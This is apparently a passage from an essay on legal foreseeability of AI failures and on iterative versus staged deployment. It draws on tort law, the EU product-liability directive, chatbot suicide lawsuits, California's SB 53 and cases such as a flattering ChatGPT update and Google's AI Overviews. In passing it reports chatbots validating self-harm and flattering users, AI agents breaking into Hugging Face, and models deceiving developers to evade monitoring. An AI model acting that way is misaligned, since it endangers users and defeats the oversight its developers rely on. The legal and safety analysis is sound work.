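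One example in the essay is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had used internally for about four months without releasing it publicly. The essay tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and outsiders would have learned what such models could do. On this view, giving access only to a few selected partners would miss most of the benefits.

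The essay includes several good counterarguments in favor of holding models back. Withholding a model that could help someone build a biological weapon probably reduces the danger in the short term. A public release also lets rival developers use the model in their own research, which could speed up the race. And a delayed release may be a first step towards slowing development.

OpenAI partly met the essay's condition when it held back GPT-6.1, because it also briefly paused training of its most capable systems. The public got GPT-6.2 about two and a half months after GPT-6, so the hold is unlikely to have caused a large jump.

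The harm from a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people can use in the meantime. Holding back a much better model for six months might deprive millions of people of something valuable. OpenAI would have needed to wait a day or two to test HH for flattery, and its users would have kept the version they already had.

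## How do courts and regulators decide what a developer should have known?

Courts mostly ask what a developer should have known, so a company can be liable for a failure that nobody on its staff foresaw. The legal tests differ in how precisely the harm had to be predictable, whether the cost of finding the fault matters, and which side has the burden of proof.

### Negligence and the general kind of harm

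Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A company has to guard against harm that a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen, but only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens.

A British case from 1963, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, is the standard illustration. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable. Similarly, the pharmacy chain could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had predicted the exact conversation in which its chatbot recommended a double dose.

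This test is close to "foreseeable in kind", but the extent of the harm also matters because it affects how much care was reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The pharmacy chain's trial indicated about 1,000 cases of bad advice in the first month. If one in 200 of those customers needed treatment costing $30,000, the expected harm would be $150,000, and leaving out a $20,000 filter that prevents it would be negligent. Even with 300 cases, the lowest plausible number, the expected harm would be $45,000, so a crude estimate can be enough to apply the test.

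The severity of a particular victim's harm need not be foreseeable. If the chain should have expected double doses to make customers ill, it has to compensate even a customer whose rare kidney disease made the illness much worse. This rule could matter for chatbots, since some of their users are unusually vulnerable.

Proof that someone actually foresaw the failure can increase what a company pays. California allows punitive damages, on top of compensation, for conscious disregard of other people's safety. A claimant suing a corporation generally has to tie that disregard to an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over company policy, so the pharmacist's unread ticket would not be enough. The oil industry similarly calls a risk "Known" only after management has dealt with it.

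### "Known or knowable" risks

Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But American courts usually require a company to warn only about risks it could have known about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas*, a 1991 asbestos case, California's Supreme Court required the claimant to show that the risk was known, or knowable from the best generally recognised science available when the company made and distributed the product.

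A "known" risk corresponds to one that somebody foresaw, and a "knowable" risk to one that was foreseeable in kind. The court held manufacturers to the standard of experts, so a company can't defend itself by saying it never read the research. It also can't argue, as it could in a negligence case, that a reasonable company would have decided not to warn.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, rely on this standard. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, they allege that OpenAI failed to warn of "known or knowable" dangers of psychological dependency when it released GPT-4o. They also allege that a proper warning would have made their son more sceptical and led him to seek help from people.

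The system card that discusses emotional reliance came out almost three months after GPT-4o's release, so on its own it cannot prove what OpenAI knew at launch. OpenAI's internal debate about Replika in 2020 is better evidence of that. The card is good evidence in cases involving people who used the model after the card came out.

A design-defect claim may not require proof that the developer could have foreseen the failure. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed a jury to find a design defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the jury concluded "through hindsight" that the design carried excessive preventable danger. Under strict liability, the jury can use hindsight because it is judging the product rather than the people who made it. A verdict that a chatbot was defective would therefore not show that its developer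 should have foreseen the failure.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to software and covers medically recognised harm to psychological health. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after it goes on sale.

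Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar defence in an older directive, and held that the state of knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible. The court's adviser said that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to read, for example, a Manchurian researcher's work published in Chinese in a local journal.

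The defence seems to cover fewer failures than the "deployment-only" grade. That grade depends on which tests were reasonable, but Article 11 of the directive does not mention the cost of discovery. Suppose only a year-long trial costing $50 million could have exposed a fault in the pharmacy chatbot. A reviewer might call the fault deployment-only, but the chain could still lose its defence because the fault was discoverable. The defence also depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, so it would not protect a company that knew about it but misjudged how common it was.

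A software manufacturer's responsibility continues after the sale. The directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, and knowledge that emerges during that time also counts. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but this exemption does not apply if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

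Suppose the pharmacy bot starts repeating garbled advice from the web, and nobody could have discovered this before launch. The chain learns of it in the third week and leaves the bot running. It could hardly use the defence against a customer hurt in the sixth week. Courts will have to decide whether it could still use the defence against someone hurt in the first week, since the text does not separate early victims from later ones.

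Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, so it does not cover the earlier launches of Bing's chatbot and HH.

EU countries can also remove the defence, so the same launch could be excusable in one country and not in another. A state that already makes companies pay for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules for all products under the older directive. A state that wants a new rule must limit it to particular types of product, justify it in the public interest and keep it proportionate. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

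| Legal test | Question for the court | Closest grade | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Would a reasonable company have foreseen this kind of harm and prevented it? | Foreseeable in kind, with the extent affecting how much care was due | The injured person |
| Failure to warn (California, strict liability) | Was the risk known or knowable to experts at the time? | Foreseen, or foreseeable in kind | The injured person |
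| Punitive damages (California) | Did somebody senior consciously disregard the danger? | Foreseen | The injured person, by clear and convincing evidence |
| EU development-risk defence | Was the defect impossible to discover with accessible knowledge? | Narrower than deployment-only | The manufacturer |

### Misuse that a developer should expect

A failure can be foreseeable even if the user broke the rules. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the dangers of both normal use and such misuse. Those duties do not apply yet, and most general chatbots are not classed as high-risk.

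The definition still helps a reviewer. The pharmacy customer who insists on two tablets is misusing the bot in a way any pharmacist would expect. Swearing at a chatbot, as Deepa Gupta did in 2022, is just as predictable. It would be harder to expect a developer to anticipate an attacker who spends months searching for an obscure string of characters that disables a safeguard, unless researchers had already described that type of attack.

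### Why courts often exclude later fixes

After a failure, a company usually changes its product. If the change would have made an earlier injury less likely, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars the injured person from using it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning.

One reason for not letting a repair made after an accident count as proof of fault is that careful companies also learn from accidents. An English judge remarked in 1869 that the world was not foolish before just because it gets wiser as it gets older. The more important reason is that companies might put off repairs if each one could be used against them in court. The rule removes one source of hindsight, but the jury still knows that somebody was hurt.

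The rule has exceptions that matter for AI. For example, if a company disputes that a precaution was feasible, the other side may show that the company later adopted it. So if a developer tells a jury that no test could have caught a fault, the other side may be allowed to present evidence that the developer built such a test a month later.

The rule also covers only changes made after the injury. OpenAI began withdrawing HH on 28 April 2025. The rule would cover that withdrawal in a case brought by someone harmed two days earlier, but if another version of GPT-4o harmed someone that September, the withdrawal would show what OpenAI already knew. When a developer updates its product every few weeks, a fix made after one person's injury will often be evidence of what the developer knew before the next person's.

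California's ban on evidence of later fixes is narrower. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1974, in *Ault v. International Harvester*, that the ban does not apply to strict liability claims. The main lawsuits over ChatGPT are in California courts and include such claims, so juries may hear about OpenAI's later fixes.

People investigating an AI failure outside court can learn a lot from how the developer fixed it. Microsoft's five-turn limit, for example, showed within days that a simple change made Bing's chatbot much less hostile. This is good evidence of how difficult prevention would have been, but it does not show that anyone at Microsoft knew before the launch that the limit was necessary. Investigators should use later fixes to judge what was feasible and rely on earlier records to judge what people knew.

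Many federal courts admit a company's own investigation of an accident as evidence, because the rule that excludes evidence of later repairs does not cover investigations. A company may therefore have more legal protection if it fixes a fault without writing down why it occurred. This gives companies a reason not to record explanations that others could learn from.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

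In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after spending a lot of time on the app. She alleged that the companies knew of the app's dangers.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that they had no legal duty to prevent a suicide. Judge Anne Conway noted that Florida law normally imposes that duty only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital, and that Garcia had cited no authority for extending it to a company that controls an app. But Florida also recognises a duty whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her conclusion that the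 companies, "by releasing Character A.I. to the public, created a foreseeable risk of harm".

The judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling did not decide what the companies should have known. The standard for a duty is also very broad, and nearly any chatbot for teenagers would create some general risk. A jury would have had to decide whether this death was a foreseeable result of the app's design.

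The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction matters for foreseeability because a developer can test a design feature before launch more easily than it can predict every sentence a character will produce.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had considered the evidence. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reports that the agreement was part of a move to settle five cases brought by families. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The May 2025 ruling therefore helps answer whether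 a developer owes a duty, but it doesn't establish what Character Technologies knew.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before Google. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they also claim ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and for that claim they don't have to prove that OpenAI foresaw anything.

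OpenAI denies the allegations. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes any harm at least partly to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Defence lawyers often list every available argument early in a case, so OpenAI may emphasise different arguments at trial.

The claim of unforeseeable use looks weak if it means that nobody could have expected a distressed person to discuss suicide with a chatbot, because in 2020 Gretchen Krueger had tested how OpenAI's technology responded to suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it did not anticipate how this particular user would behave, but the test in negligence is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. HH is not a direct cause in this case, because Adam Raine died before OpenAI released it.

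No court has decided whether OpenAI should have foreseen his death. In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint handling. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge could be appointed. They were still pending in October, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that an advocacy group expected four new suits to join them.

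Some newer claims try to prove knowledge in other ways. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec treats copyright as a limit users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the missing safeguard.

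If the comparison holds, it is evidence that a stricter rule was feasible. The medical guidance also suggests that OpenAI had identified medical advice as a risk. Neither point shows that anyone foresaw a chatbot planning a patient's withdrawal from a drug. OpenAI could also argue that a firm limit would deprive many people of useful health information.

In another case, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the claimant alleges that she wrote to OpenAI, named a user who was creating defamatory reports about her with ChatGPT, and asked the company to intervene. If she proves that OpenAI received her message, the parties will have little need to argue about what it could have known before launch, because her claim covers what happened after she wrote.

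### Four nonprofits against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued under California's law against unfair business practices. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The groups also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

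The complaint's opening relies mostly on the companies' own leaders to show what the companies knew. The nonprofits quote Sam Altman's prediction in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. They also cite an investor filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

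These statements are too general to show that a company foresaw a particular failure, but the recent incidents in the complaint are more specific. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could not credibly call a similar break-in unforeseeable.

The nonprofits need to persuade a court that the danger justifies stopping a whole line of research. They don't need to match an old warning to a past failure, which the Raines might have to do, because they want to prevent future harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had formally responded.

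State governments are seeking similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued the company in October, asking a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

### Which records would help a later reviewer?

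Lawsuits reveal documents years after the event, if at all. Several newer duties and promises should create dated records sooner.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. The flattery in HH would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident. A report about one incident can prove that a developer knew of the danger before the next one. But the state exempts the reports from public records requests, so an outside reviewer may see only anonymised summaries.

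SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks when they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These reports and updates would preserve the date of a warning, what it described and how the company responded. The protection covers warnings of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It might not protect a tester who is worried that a chatbot flatters its users.

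The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, commits the makers of the most powerful models to analyse the causes of serious incidents and report any related patterns they have found, including near misses. A single death can count as a serious incident, so the code covers cases that fall below California's threshold for catastrophe. These reports would help to establish the extent of a problem, but investigators write them knowing the outcome, so a reviewer should also ask for the original test results.

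In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. If evaluators kept notes on every launch, reviewers would have the warnings that preceded successful launches as well as failures, and could work out how often such warnings were followed by failure instead of guessing. The value of these notes would depend largely on whether evaluators could keep their own copies and publish disagreements without the company's approval.

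In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before training continues. The pharmacy chain might claim in its safety case that its bot won't recommend a double dose, citing 1,200 clean test conversations and assuming that insistent customers will behave much like others. If the bot then fails with an insistent customer, a reviewer can see which assumption was wrong and ask whether anyone had reason to doubt it.

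A good safety case would help most in judging foreseeability because it records the company's reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. But the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead, so they may leave out a danger or treat a doubtful assumption as settled. The best record would combine a safety case with written objections from an outside evaluator who had access to the same tests. If OpenAI's version covers mainly the dangers of training powerful models, developers would also need safety cases for ordinary product updates such as HH.

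### Do lawsuits discourage written warnings?

An employee's written warning that "this bot will hurt someone" may become the most damaging exhibit in a later trial. A lawyer might therefore advise the employee to raise the concern by phone, or have lawyers run the investigation so that the company can claim the results are confidential. The company would then have a worse record to learn from.

Good evidence from outside AI safety shows that large technology companies respond to this pressure. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the lengths to which Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and opponents in court. AI developers would plausibly do the same with safety warnings, but nobody has measured how many they lose this way.

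Recent lawsuits give developers reasons to be cautious about what they say publicly. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and that nonprofits rely on executives' frank remarks about risk. A public promise to be careful can also lead to a claim. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

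But leaving safety concerns unrecorded protects a company less than it might seem. In a negligence case, the company is still liable for what it should have known, and a jury may regard the lack of any safety records as careless in itself. Written evidence that managers investigated a warning and had good reasons to proceed can be the company's best defence. The EU directive adds another incentive to keep records, because a manufacturer has to prove that a defect was undiscoverable. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

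These incentives work best for a company that responds to warnings. A company that ignores them may still prefer not to have them in writing, since a written warning can turn ordinary negligence into conscious disregard. Required records, such as safety cases and evaluators' notes, reduce that temptation because managers cannot keep only the favourable ones.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents, and people suing for damages cannot use its accident reports as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep an investigator's analysis out of lawsuits while letting victims use the original tests and warnings. If the rule also excluded the original warnings, a company could hide proof of what it knew by giving it to the investigators.

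## What do these verdicts do to the case for iterative deployment?

Bing's hostility and HH's flattery were both foreseeable in kind, so neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can claim that it had to release its chatbot to everyone to discover the problem. This weakens the argument that releasing AI in steps makes it safer. How much depends on whether developers learned other things from releases that they could not have learned from tests, and on how much harm people suffered in the meantime.

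### Credit and cost

A release makes AI safer only if the developer learns something from it that they could not have learned with less harm, and if what they learn prevents more harm than the release causes.

Let v be the harm that a lesson prevents in later versions, and c the cost of the cheapest test or trial that would have taught the same lesson. The release earns whichever is smaller. If a $500 test would have revealed a fault, the release saved the developer $500, even if knowing about the fault prevents a million dollars of harm. With H for the harm people suffer while the developer is learning, the balance is:

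min(v₁, c₁) + min(v₂, c₂) + … − H

Suppose the pharmacy chain learns two things from its launch. The first is that the bot recommends double doses. Knowing this prevents $1,000,000 of harm over the next year, but a $500 test would also have revealed it. The second is that the bot repeats garbled advice from the web. Knowing this prevents $200,000 of harm, and no reasonable test would have revealed it. Meanwhile, customers suffer $150,000 of harm from double doses and $20,000 from garbled advice.

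If the chain credits the release with the full value of both lessons, it gets a net gain of $1,030,000. The correct figure is $30,500, because the release should be credited with only $500 for the first lesson. If the chain had tested the bot and fixed the double doses before launching, the net gain would have been $180,000.

If a failure was foreseeable, iterative deployment loses most of the credit for the lesson learned, and the harm was avoidable. That is a reason to test before release, but it does not prove that the chain should have kept the bot off the market. The decision to test also has to account for any harm from the delay, which is considerable when a trial holds back a much safer product for a year.

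### Other reasons to release

A company can also justify a release by its benefits. If the pharmacy bot saves thousands of customers a trip to the doctor, the chain may be right to launch it even if the company learns nothing from the launch. But the chain then has to argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, and it can't also describe the harm as necessary for making AI safer.

Bing and HH are a biased sample of what developers learn from releases, because journalists write about failures that embarrass a company and rarely about minor faults that its engineers notice in ordinary use and repair. Even if these two failures no longer count as evidence for iterative deployment, the lessons from minor faults still do. A developer could make those lessons visible by publishing what it learned from each release and why its tests had missed it.

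A public failure can also push a company to act on something it already knew. After HH, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. That promise can count as a gain if the only question is whether future models will be safer, but it should not count in OpenAI's favour when judging the company, because that would give it credit for neglecting a problem its own staff had discussed.

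### Misuse of GPT-3

By March 2022, OpenAI had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and some kinds of abuse, such as spam for dubious medical products, were more common than it had expected.

Spam itself should not have surprised anyone at OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, listed spam and phishing as possible misuses, along with fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes.

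The paper also gave a clue to the extent of this misuse, noting that many of these activities require people who can write well enough and that a fluent model could remove that requirement. Spammers who already paid for writing were therefore obvious early customers. But a list of possible abuses does not show which will be most common, and the paper warned that abusers often use a model in ways its makers never intended. OpenAI's 2022 account gives no figures for each type of misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how wrong the company's expectations were.

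OpenAI also reported the role-playing of racist fantasies, which is a better candidate for a new lesson because the paper's list did not include it. Still, Microsoft's Tay had posted racist messages in 2016, and a tester could easily have asked GPT-3 to play a racist character.

OpenAI learned all this while it was still restricting access. GPT-3 started as a private beta, and the company reviewed what developers wanted to build and limited how much they could use the model. It removed the waiting list only shortly before its 2022 account, once it was more confident it could detect misuse. A lesson from a limited release is, by definition, not deployment-only. The GPT-3 experience is good evidence for widening access slowly, but not for launching to everyone at once.

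### Rocks, glue and Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews, search summaries written by a language model, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared absurd examples. One summary used a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?" Another repeated a forum joke about using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's *AI Overviews* says the company had tested the feature with red teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on part of its real traffic. It argues that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Almost nobody had asked Google about eating rocks before, and few serious web pages discussed it, a gap that search engineers call a data void.

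Google could have predicted this type of failure, though not that particular question. It acknowledges that misread queries, misunderstood language and a lack of good information also cause problems in its other search features. Testers could have collected 500 satirical articles and forum jokes and asked the question each one appears to answer. Within a couple of weeks of the complaints, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and forum posts, so a remedy was feasible.

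The extent of the errors is harder to judge. Google found a content policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. At that rate, testers who chose queries at random would need at least 21 million for a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation. But the figure covers harmful or obscene content, and a silly answer might not count, so it does not show how often the summaries were wrong.

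Publicity changed what people searched for. Google noticed nonsensical queries that seemed designed to produce errors. An unpublicized trial on ordinary traffic could not have revealed these queries, but a red team competing for a small prize for the silliest answer might have produced similar ones.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to fare worst. Only some parts of the research needed a product that was already popular.

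*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared survey replies from 1,743 heavy users of voice mode with those of 2,333 randomly chosen voice users. The differences were small. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

The researchers also used a program to search the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users rarely or never showed a given cue. A small number showed it in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would have hidden.

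The clearest evidence about well-being came from the trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom only 981 finished the trial. They gave participants special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation.

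Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. For the same amount of use, people who used a voice chatbot did slightly better than people who typed, but this advantage faded with long daily use.

The correlation between total time using the chatbot and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between people. It may not have caused even that, because participants who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

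OpenAI could have run this trial before offering voice mode to the public, since the recruits used accounts created for the study. OpenAI had already described this kind of harm in its GPT-4o system card.

The trial could not show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The researchers looked for extreme users by identifying the 1,000 accounts that had sent the most voice messages each day. That method needs many people using the product as they like, though a limited release to 100,000 volunteers would also have revealed some extreme users.

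| Candidate lesson | Was the kind foreseeable? | Was the extent foreseeable? | What wider use added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam written with GPT-3 | Yes, and OpenAI had foreseen it | Partly | Which abuses became most common |
| Jokes and satire in AI Overviews | Yes | Partly, with targeted tests | How people would search once the errors were famous |
| Harm to heavy ChatGPT users | Yes, and OpenAI had foreseen it | Partly, for moderate use | How many people would use it for hours |

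Developers could have learned at least part of each of these lessons before release. Wider use mostly showed them how common a problem was and how people reacted to it. This is useful, but a developer that already knows about a type of failure can prepare a safeguard before it knows exactly how common the failure is.

### Can anyone imagine how people will use AI?

Defenders of iterative deployment argue that a few hundred testers cannot match the variety of millions of users, some of whom are criminals looking for new ideas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals win a victim's trust and then steal their money. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages. They often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf.

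No tester would have thought of the golf, but a developer does not need that detail to foresee that scammers will want friendly messages in fluent English. OpenAI's 2020 paper had already listed phishing and other deception. The detail does help investigators find the accounts involved, so a company can learn from real use how to catch a kind of abuse it foresaw years earlier.

People who accept that tests miss things can still reject early release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that some dangers may appear only once a system is operating in the real world. It concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development starts. Bing, one of its examples, is a poor choice because the chatbot had already been hostile in the Indian trial. But the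 reasoning is sound. If tests cannot establish that a system is safe, that may be a reason to hold it back.

The reply is that waiting for certainty could take decades. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that nuclear regulators focus on damage to the reactor core, and that drug regulators check a medicine against health measures chosen in advance. AI could go wrong in many more ways, and nobody can study the dangers of systems that do not exist yet. He therefore wants companies to publish rough safety policies early and keep improving them. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

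Karnofsky is writing about safety policies, and his argument is weaker for products, because a company can correct a badly written policy before anyone gets hurt, but a faulty chatbot may hurt people before the company notices. His advice to critics still applies. He suggests they care less about whether a first version is rigorous and more about whether the company keeps revising it and answers the questions it left open.

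### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made the critics' case against iterative deployment in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He imagines a drug company saying it will address a medicine's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment". Nobody would accept that, he argues, because drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. He calls the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure" and wants AI companies to test their products on informed volunteers first.

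He is right that releasing a faulty product again and again does not repair it, but "utterly empty" is too strong, because developers sometimes do repair it. After seeing how people misused GPT-3, OpenAI built programs to detect content such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, and used them to filter the training data for later models.

The comparison with medicines also partly supports learning from use. Regulators approve many medicines with known side effects because the benefits outweigh them. Mizrahi himself notes that researchers continue to study a drug after approval to learn about its long-term effects and how it works in a larger population. Medicines are also released in steps, but before each step the company has to pass a test judged by somebody outside the company.

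His point about consent is harder to answer, because a user who suffers while a developer learns doesn't benefit from the safer version that comes later and may not know they were part of an experiment. The 981 people in the ChatGPT trial knew they were in one, agreed to it and received $100. Phang and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT's users should be told about any experiment on emotional well-being and choose whether to join. By that standard, a company that compares chatbot personalities in an ordinary A/B test should ask its users first, at least if one personality might make them more dependent.

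### Staged release with conditions

Zvi takes a middle position and thinks a developer can release today's models step by step if it also uses the releases to work out when to stop.

He defends OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 in 2019, which many people later thought foolish. Critics wanted the company to publish the model itself, so that anyone could run a copy. Nobody knew what misuse would follow, and OpenAI could not have recalled the copies. Fears of misuse turned out to be exaggerated, but he points out that this became clear only in hindsight. A developer should test such fears while it can still switch the model off.

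Releasing in small steps limits the harm a hidden fault can do. Suppose the pharmacy chain repairs its bot and then finds that it gives no dangerous advice to 2,000 customers. By the rule for clean tests, the chain can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 667. If it then launches to 400,000 customers, up to about 600 of them could still get dangerous advice.

If the chain first expands to 20,000 customers, it should expect at most about 30 cases. If it sees none, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 1 in 6,667, and the launch to 400,000 should produce no more than about 60. The extra stage reduces the worst plausible result from 600 cases to fewer than 100. This works only if the chain reads enough transcripts to notice the failures and the customers at each stage resemble those at the next.

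For a staged release to count as a safety method, the developer could write down a few conditions before each step:

- which questions the step should answer, and why a cheaper test would not answer them;
- how many people will take part, and whether they have agreed to it;
- what result would stop the expansion;
- how quickly the company can restore the earlier version.

OpenAI has moved towards different safeguards for different stages. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated computer environments) for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release. HH would be a good test of such a system because it was an ordinary update that would have needed a stopping rule for flattery.

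Such conditions do not cover every downside of a release. Zvi argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and that releasing a model can help other developers copy it. Counting harmful replies in a trial could not measure these effects.

### Releases make later failures easier to foresee

The most persuasive answer to the critics is that earlier releases supply the data for predicting later failures. Deployment simulation depends on conversations from an earlier release, and Williams and colleagues reported that it could have exposed calculator hacking before that behaviour reached the public. If Mizrahi's rule had kept every chatbot in controlled trials, developers would have known much less about what people ask them.

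On this argument, a release can be valuable even if nothing goes wrong, because ordinary conversations are useful too. The release also lets a developer compare its forecasts with what happened, which is the only way to know whether to trust the simulation.

But the data can be collected more easily. WildChat offered people free access to two ChatGPT models and asked for explicit consent to publish their conversations anonymously. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from this public collection were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

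Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies. A typical forecast from public data would be about 41 or 244, and one from private data about 57 or 175. Private data is clearly better, but someone deciding whether a problem needs attention would often reach the same conclusion from either. Under the credit-and-cost rule, OpenAI's general releases get credit only for reducing the typical error from a factor of 2.44 to 1.75.

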